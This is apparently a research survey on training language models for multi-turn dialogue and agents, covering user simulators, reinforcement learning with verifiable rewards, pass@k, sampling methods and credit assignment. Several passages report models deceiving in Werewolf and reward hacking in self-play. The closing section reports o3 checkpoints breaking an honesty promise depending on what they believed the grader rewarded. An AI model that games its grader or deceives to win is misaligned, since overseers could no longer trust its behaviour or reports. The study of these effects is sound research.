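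The simulated customers were too easy to help. They gave more information at the start and rarely complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people, and only 1 per cent of its turns were short, compared with 29 per cent for people. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. Language models also rated the agent as more human-like and more worth using again than people did. A reward from a simulated user can therefore be too high because the conversation goes too smoothly and because the judge is too generous.

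Simulators fine-tuned on human text did badly in this study. UserLM-8B was fine-tuned on WildChat, as was Suh and colleagues' best simulator, but it scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think such models are poor at following complicated role instructions. The customer-service tasks require the simulated user to follow a script, while Suh and colleagues tested ordinary chat, which is what WildChat contains, so a simulator that works for training a writing assistant may be useless for training a booking agent.

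Training the simulator for a high score does not solve the problem either. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. In one version, a language model rewarded predictions that matched the meaning and information of the real line. The rewards rose throughout training, but the model became wordy and overeager. In blind comparisons, human judges never preferred its lines to the real ones:

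| Training | Average log-probability of the real line | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with written reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with written reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A perfect imitation would win half the time. The last version writes a reasoning text $z$ before it predicts the line $y$ from the conversation $x$, and training maximises

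$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the real line more probable. The average log-probability of that line given the reasoning is never higher than $\log p(y \mid x)$, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the likelihood. The comparison used only 100 samples and two judges, and the conversations were between people, not with an assistant. But the result makes sense, because a simulator should do what people usually do, and likelihood measures that. Training an assistant for outcomes may therefore require a simulated user trained for likelihood.

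### Models that get lost in conversation

Laban and colleagues studied a narrower, more easily measured form of one of the problems behind CollabLLM. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Across fifteen models, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent compared with giving the models the full instructions at once. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them.

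*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the immediate reply, without simulating the rest of the conversation. A language model removes one or two necessary facts from some of the mathematics problems in the training data. For a complete problem, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For an incomplete problem, the reward is 1 if the model being trained asks for clarification, discusses the problem, hedges or declines to answer, and 0 if it attempts an answer.

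They tested the method on school mathematics problems revealed piece by piece:

| Model | Original | Standard reinforcement learning | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |

ICPO's gains over standard reinforcement learning are 26 and 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues report an average of 75 per cent, but that figure matches the gain over the original models. Standard training made the models answer incomplete questions more readily, but their accuracy in these conversations rose, so the claim that it harms multi-turn conversation needs qualifying. ICPO's reward is also crude, because it scores a flat refusal as highly as a question about exactly the right missing fact.

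In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), two of whom had worked on CollabLLM, train a model to respond in conversation as it would if it had all the information at once. They avoid reinforcement learning because simulating long conversations takes a lot of compute and a single reward at the end does not show which turns were responsible for the outcome.

The method has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for details until it has enough information. In the second, one copy of the model receives the whole problem in a single message, and another receives it spread over several turns, including its own earlier replies. Training moves the second copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the first for each token of the final answer. The first copy acts as the teacher, so the method needs no stronger model or value function.

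With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the piece-by-piece problems rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent, about the same as the 71.5 per cent the original model scored when given all the information in one message. The first stage alone raised it to 55.6 per cent. Across five models, the method reached 92 to 100 per cent of the original single-message accuracy, and for four of them it shortened conversations by 17 to 33 per cent, but the smallest model's accuracy on single-message problems fell by 7.6 points.

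Both projects tested Qwen2.5-7B. ICPO raised its score by 20.0 points and Found in Conversation raised it by 19.8. The original model scored 35.4 per cent in one study and 58.9 per cent in the other, so the test conditions must have differed and the final scores are not comparable.

Found in Conversation requires a version of the task that fits into one message, such as a mathematics problem, a database query or a command to a program. CollabLLM was designed for people who have yet to decide what their article should say, and their task has no such version. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and never changes its goal. In a small test where the user gave false values and later corrected them, accuracy did not drop substantially.

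### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the same model plays every participant in a conversation, so there is no separate user simulator. Each participant has its own character and goal, and the model learns from all of their turns. Each participant receives one reward at the end of the conversation.

To assign credit in long conversations, the training program estimates how much each turn improved the expected result. It treats that estimate as a reward at the end of the turn and distributes it among the turn's tokens. This is less noisy than using a single reward at the end of the conversation.

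In one setting, two characters with conflicting aims talk until one succeeds or leaves, and GPT-5 scores them on goals, relationships and other criteria. In 100 conversations with the original 7-billion-parameter model, the trained model scored higher, especially for seeking compromise. For example, an apple seller who wanted $2.00 a pound offered $1.80 to a buyer willing to buy in bulk. Training rewarded compromise only indirectly, by rewarding good relationships and partial success, which compromise helps to achieve.

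The other setting was Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. Players on the winning team received a reward of 1, and the others 0. Elimination in an earlier round reduced a player's reward by a quarter. When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. Surviving werewolves had concealed their identity in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for those voted out. Lying is part of Werewolf, but a reward for winning can also teach deception in other settings, as it did in the negotiation programs.

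Self-play also produced nonsense, as it had when Facebook's researchers updated both of their negotiators together. One team always wins at Werewolf, so a player can earn a reward even if it repeats the game's instructions or mixes several languages. Jiang and colleagues started with supervised training on good conversations, had GPT-5 check every turn, and cancelled the reward for turns that failed. They also stopped training when too many turns failed. Training broke down without these measures, and the researchers still describe reward hacking as a central unsolved problem even with them.

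### Scoring the whole conversation

Most data for training reward models consist of pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply. These pairs provide little training in detecting when an assistant contradicts itself or forgets an earlier request. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates pairs that differ over several turns.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, continues the beginning of an existing conversation twice, playing both the user and the assistant. In one continuation, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it secretly changes each of the user's questions a little and answers the changed version. These replies are fluent but don't quite answer what the user asked, so the second conversation is worse throughout, and no person has to compare the two.

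Li and colleagues added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent, mainly because its reasoning score rose from 78.6 to 82.5. RewardBench consists mostly of single replies, so the result shows that the new data did not harm ordinary scoring, but it does not show that the model judges conversations better.

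The researchers used the new reward model to choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each turn of a three-turn conversation. This is best-of-N without look-ahead, since the model scores the conversation up to the current reply and does not predict the user's answer. Conversations produced with the new reward model beat those produced with one trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training pairs, played the user in the test and judged the results, so the new reward model may have won partly because it agreed more closely with Gemini's preferences.

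## Agents trained on task success, compared with better sampling

A program can check some outcomes, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests, without a simulated user or a judge. Reinforcement learning on these outcomes produces large gains, but it raises a doubt that Choshen and colleagues also raised about translation, where even a constant reward seemed to help by sharpening the model's existing preferences. A language model gives some probability to correct solutions before this training begins. If the training only makes those solutions more frequent, better sampling might find them without it.

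### Solving a problem in k attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives each finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Most of the studies below use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

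Accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish a model that solves new problems from one that solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ per sample, this is $1-(1-q)^k$. To estimate it, they draw $n$ samples, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

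The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four samples is correct, pass@2 is 0.5.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 16 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 per cent. Pass@k measures whether a model can reach a correct answer, but not how useful the model is, since someone still has to recognise that answer among the $k$ attempts.

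### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. The results followed the same pattern for programming and for problems that include pictures.

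A base model could reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that the base model rarely answered correctly, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. On a harder competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions high probabilities, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

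Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. The models they trained had single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so none came close to using everything the base model could already do. However, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones. They leave open whether much longer training would change this, and suggest that interaction over several turns might.

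Part of this result follows from the opening section's formula, in which the best policy is the original model reweighted by reward. But the formula does not predict that pass@k will fall. With a reward of 1 or 0, a success probability of $q$ becomes

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}$$

which is higher than $q$ for every problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The lost problems are therefore a fault of the training process. One likely cause is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Updates for easier problems meanwhile change the same weights.

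### Sharpening whole texts

If a trained model is only a sharper version of its base model, a decoder should be able to sample from the sharpened distribution directly. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without reward or training. They raised the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and rescaled, which shifts probability from improbable texts to probable ones.

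This differs from sampling at a low temperature, which raises the probability of each token to a power separately. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow A, so those texts have probabilities of 0.2 each. Only one ending can follow B, and that text has a probability of 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$:

| First token | Squaring whole texts | Chance of choosing it | Squaring the token | Chance of choosing it |
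|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12 | 43% | 0.6² = 0.36 | 69% |
| B | 0.4² = 0.16 | 57% | 0.4² = 0.16 | 31% |

Squaring whole texts favours B because B leads to the single most probable text. In general, the weight of a token $a$ after the text so far, $s$, is

$$p(a \mid s)^{\alpha} \sum_{f} p(f \mid s, a)^{\alpha}$$

where $f$ runs over the possible continuations. The sum is 1/3 for A and 1 for B. It acts as a value function, since it depends on everything that could follow the token, and it is high when the model is confident about how the text will continue.

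Sampling by the likelihood of whole texts therefore already takes into account how a text will continue when choosing its earlier tokens. The sharpened distribution is an instance of the KL-penalised policy from the opening section, with the text's log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. Sharpening helps with reasoning to the extent that the model's most probable solutions are also correct. A very high $\alpha$ would concentrate the distribution on the single most probable text, which for translation was often empty.

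Nobody can add up the powers of all possible texts, so Karan and Du sample approximately:

1. The model adds a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler keeps the new version or returns to the old one, depending on the ratio of their sharpened probabilities and on how readily the model proposes each. The sum over all texts cancels out of this ratio.
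4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

If the rewrites came from the unmodified model, the sampler would accept every version more probable than the current text. With $\alpha = 4$, as in the experiments, it would accept a version half as probable one time in eight.

These are the results for mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval). The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics:

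| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened whole texts | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
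| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming. Its answers also stayed varied, so its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than GRPO's for every $k$ above 1. Sampling's large lead on Phi-3.5-mini is weaker evidence in its favour, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

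In the low-temperature column, lowering the temperature alone produced 77 per cent of the mathematics gain for the first model and 63 per cent for the second. Looking ahead over whole texts added a further 5.8 and 7.8 points.

The sampler generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with a set of weighted partial texts and runs 7 to 40 times faster at comparable accuracy. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that a random position usually falls where the model is nearly certain of the next token, so most rewrites are wasted. Their sampler rewrites from positions where the model is uncertain.

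### A few tokens the base model would not choose

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit of training each explanation accounts for. They mainly compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained using GRPO. On MATH500, sharpening whole texts accounted for 18 per cent of the gain from training for this model, and 19 to 27 per cent for two others. On 120 problems from the AIME competition, where training raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, sharpening brought no consistent gain over greedy decoding.

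This is much less than Karan and Du found. The baseline explains some of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues compared sharpening with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. The AIME solutions were also longer, and sharpening raised the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent and the share without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. More probable text was again less useful, as it is when beam search gets stuck in a loop.

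The researchers then let the base model write almost everything. Wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, the decoder took the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. They compared this with simpler changes to the base model:

| AIME problems | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
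| The same, with its own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Taking 4 per cent of the tokens from the trained model recovered about 90 per cent of the gain. The trained model opens with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third. The rest came from later tokens that the base model would not have ranked first. Most of these were ordinary changes of wording. Few were words such as "Wait", which trained models often write before they check their work, and inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model worse.

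A small share of tokens can change the whole solution, because the base model continues from each token taken from the trained model. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61.5 per cent of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the mixture solved 67.5 per cent. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but fell just short of significance over the base model. The trained model's token choices therefore seem to help on more problems than that model solves alone, perhaps because the base model's variety makes up for what training removed. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mixture of two models cannot prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

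### Agents that act over many turns

An agent, such as a program that searches documents or writes and tests code, has to act, see what happens and act again, whereas a mathematics problem is given in full at the start. The agent's success depends on the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds within $T$ turns.

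They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, each of up to five turns, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. The difference from imitation is clearer, since a model trained on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73. Reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation did not, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning did not.

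Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, ran a broader test with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks:

- In FrozenLake, the agent finds its way across a grid in up to 70 moves.
- In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises it, up to 10 times.
- BFCL requires calls to software tools, with up to 24 turns.
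- InterCode-SQL requires database queries, with up to 10 turns.
- Terminal-Bench sets jobs on a computer's command line, with up to 50 turns.

In contrast to Yue and colleagues' results, the trained models continued to outperform the base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This was true on all five tasks, and on the first four it was also true of two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

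Better individual actions do not explain the trained model's higher task success. The researchers sampled 16 actions from each model in the same situations and scored them by exact calculation in FrozenLake and by unit tests in DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8 per cent of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8 per cent in DeepCoder-MT. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for finishing the task rose while the average quality of single steps fell.

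The trained model recovered from mistakes more often than the base model. When the researchers introduced a mistake, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7 per cent of FrozenLake situations and 67.3 per cent of DeepCoder-MT ones. It went on to succeed in 51.3 per cent of these FrozenLake attempts, compared with 38.6 per cent for the base model, and in 38.5 per cent of the DeepCoder-MT programs, compared with 22.9 per cent.

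### Probable actions, improbable trajectories

On Terminal-Bench, Zhu and colleagues also measured how unlikely the trained model's actions were under the base model, using the negative logarithm of each action's probability. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The ranges overlap substantially, and the gap corresponds to a factor of about 7 in probability, so individual actions were still plausible under the base model.

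For a whole trajectory, the record of an attempt from start to finish, they added up the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over every turn:

$$\sum_{i} \big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(r_i \mid h_i) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(r_i \mid h_i)\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is everything the model writes at turn $i$, including its reasoning, and $h_i$ is the history before it. The sum reached about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories and 26 for the base model's. A log-ratio of 228 means a trajectory is about $10^{99}$ times as probable under the trained model as under the base model.

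That ratio refers to one exact wording, and the base model could succeed in other words, so it does not mean that the base model has one chance in $10^{99}$ of success. Over a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, an average advantage of 2.3 per cent per token is enough to produce such a ratio. The two measurements are also not quite comparable, because the first covers only the actions and the second includes the reasoning as well.

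The log-ratio cannot be positive when averaged over everything the base model writes, because no other model can give a higher average log-probability to that output. The positive figure of 26 for the base model's successes suggests that training made those successful trajectories more probable. Part of the training's effect is therefore the reweighting that Yue and colleagues described.

### How both findings can hold

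The length of the task can reconcile the results. Suppose two agents each make a mistake at 30 per cent of steps, so their single actions are equally good. The base agent recovers from half of its mistakes and the trained agent from 90 per cent, and any other mistake ruins the attempt. An attempt then survives each step with probability 0.85 or 0.97:

| Task length | Base, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Base, 128 attempts | Trained, 128 attempts |
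|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 44% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 steps | 0.03% | 22% | 4% | 100% |

On the short task, repeated sampling lets the base agent catch up with the trained one, as in the mathematics studies. On the long task, the base agent is still behind after 128 attempts, even though it often takes each of the actions required, but it would reach 95 per cent with 10,000 attempts. The trained agent's lead at $k = 128$ therefore does not show that training created an ability the base model lacked entirely. The lead still matters in practice, because few users can pay for 10,000 attempts and check them all.

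Mathematical solutions, like agent tasks, can be long and contain recoverable mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged training extended the range of problems a model could solve. How rarely the base model succeeds, compared with the number of attempts, should matter more than whether the task is mathematical or agentic.

Recovery also takes turns. With a quarter of the usual number, the advantage of training disappeared or reversed. These are the shares of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter models solved in eight attempts. BudgetMix, the researchers' remedy, varies the turn limit at random during training:

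| Task | Base, quarter of turns | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix | Base, all turns | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

BudgetMix improved performance under tight limits without harming it under loose ones. The prompt always states the limit, and only BudgetMix training included short limits, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them. An agent that relies on recovering from mistakes is also riskier than its success rate suggests when its actions cannot be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a database.

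### Which step deserved the credit

Training on the final result alone gives little information about which of 50 actions helped. PPO addresses this with a critic, a value function that predicts future reward at each step. An action gets credit if it raises this prediction.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, checked whether such critics rank actions correctly. They tried several actions from the same point in a task, continued each to the end several times, and compared the average results with the critic's ranking. The critic was less accurate for actions further from the end of the task, and its rankings of the earliest actions were close to random.

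Their method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, $p_t$, which predicts the probability that the task will eventually succeed. At the end, the real result, 1 or 0, replaces the prediction. The credit for action $t$ is the change in this probability plus a shrinking share of later changes:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l})$$

Suppose a shopping agent takes three actions. The predicted chance of success starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after a good search, falls to 0.3 when the agent opens the wrong product, and ends at 1 when it finds and buys the right one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three actions get credits of 0.175, −0.05 and 0.7. A method that uses only the final result would reward opening the wrong product as much as the other two actions.

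A poor predictor would assign misleading credit, so SCALE multiplies the predictor's credit by a reliability weight before adding it to PPO's usual credit. The weight is the product of two scores. One compares the squared error of the predictions with that of always guessing the average success rate, and the other measures how much of the variation in success the predictions explain. The two scores differ only by the square of the predictor's average error, though Liu and colleagues present them as complementary. If that average error is zero, the scores are equal and the weight is the square of the share of variation explained.

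The results below are success rates, or average accuracy over four attempts in the last two rows. The first three rows use a model with 7 billion parameters and the others one with 8 billion:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | Best other method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.4% | 77.6% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 24.0% | 49.1% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 68.7% | 66.1% | 79.7% | 83.8% |
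| Tool calls (BFCL) | 36.3% | 37.8% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | 26.7% | 31.7% | 50.4% | 49.1% |

SCALE does much better than PPO but only modestly better than the best rival, and it is slightly behind that rival in the last row. It is also unclear how much the success predictions contribute. By the paper's formulas, SCALE without the success output should be ordinary PPO, but that version scored 43.3 per cent on BFCL, 7 points above PPO, so something else seems to account for almost half of the gain there. In theory, the success output adds little when the only reward is 1 for success at the end, because the expected reward is then the probability of success, apart from discounting. Any benefit has to come from easier or more stable learning. Unlike a guided decoder's value function, the critic adds no computation once the agent is in use.

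### Learning to please the grader

Better credit assignment makes a model better at earning its reward, whatever the reward measures. A model can learn to do a task well or to work out what the grader will reward, and the two often look the same in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that only passes the tests. If the model refrains because a grader would probably notice, it is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It behaves as intended, but it would lose its reason to do so if there were no grader.

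To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they reversed these preferences. They kept this information out of the prompt because models often recognise such prompts as tests.

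They applied the method to checkpoints, saved copies from different stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
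|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model's coding style also moved further towards the grader's supposed preferences as training progressed. When the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and company leadership, the effect changed little during training, so the late model had not simply become more easily influenced by documents.

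Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. A version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour by 86 points towards the grader's preferences, compared with 33 for the original.

The o3 trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The effect also does not seem to follow from every use of verifiable rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

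Højmark and colleagues still expect reward-seeking to increase as developers scale up reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader will reward scores well in many environments. Developers usually vary the training tasks to stop a model from relying on a shortcut that works in only a few of them. That may not work here, since a model that guesses correctly earns as much reward as one that does what its developers intend. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to test such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their mathematical framework for describing how strongly different training pressures make a trait more common.
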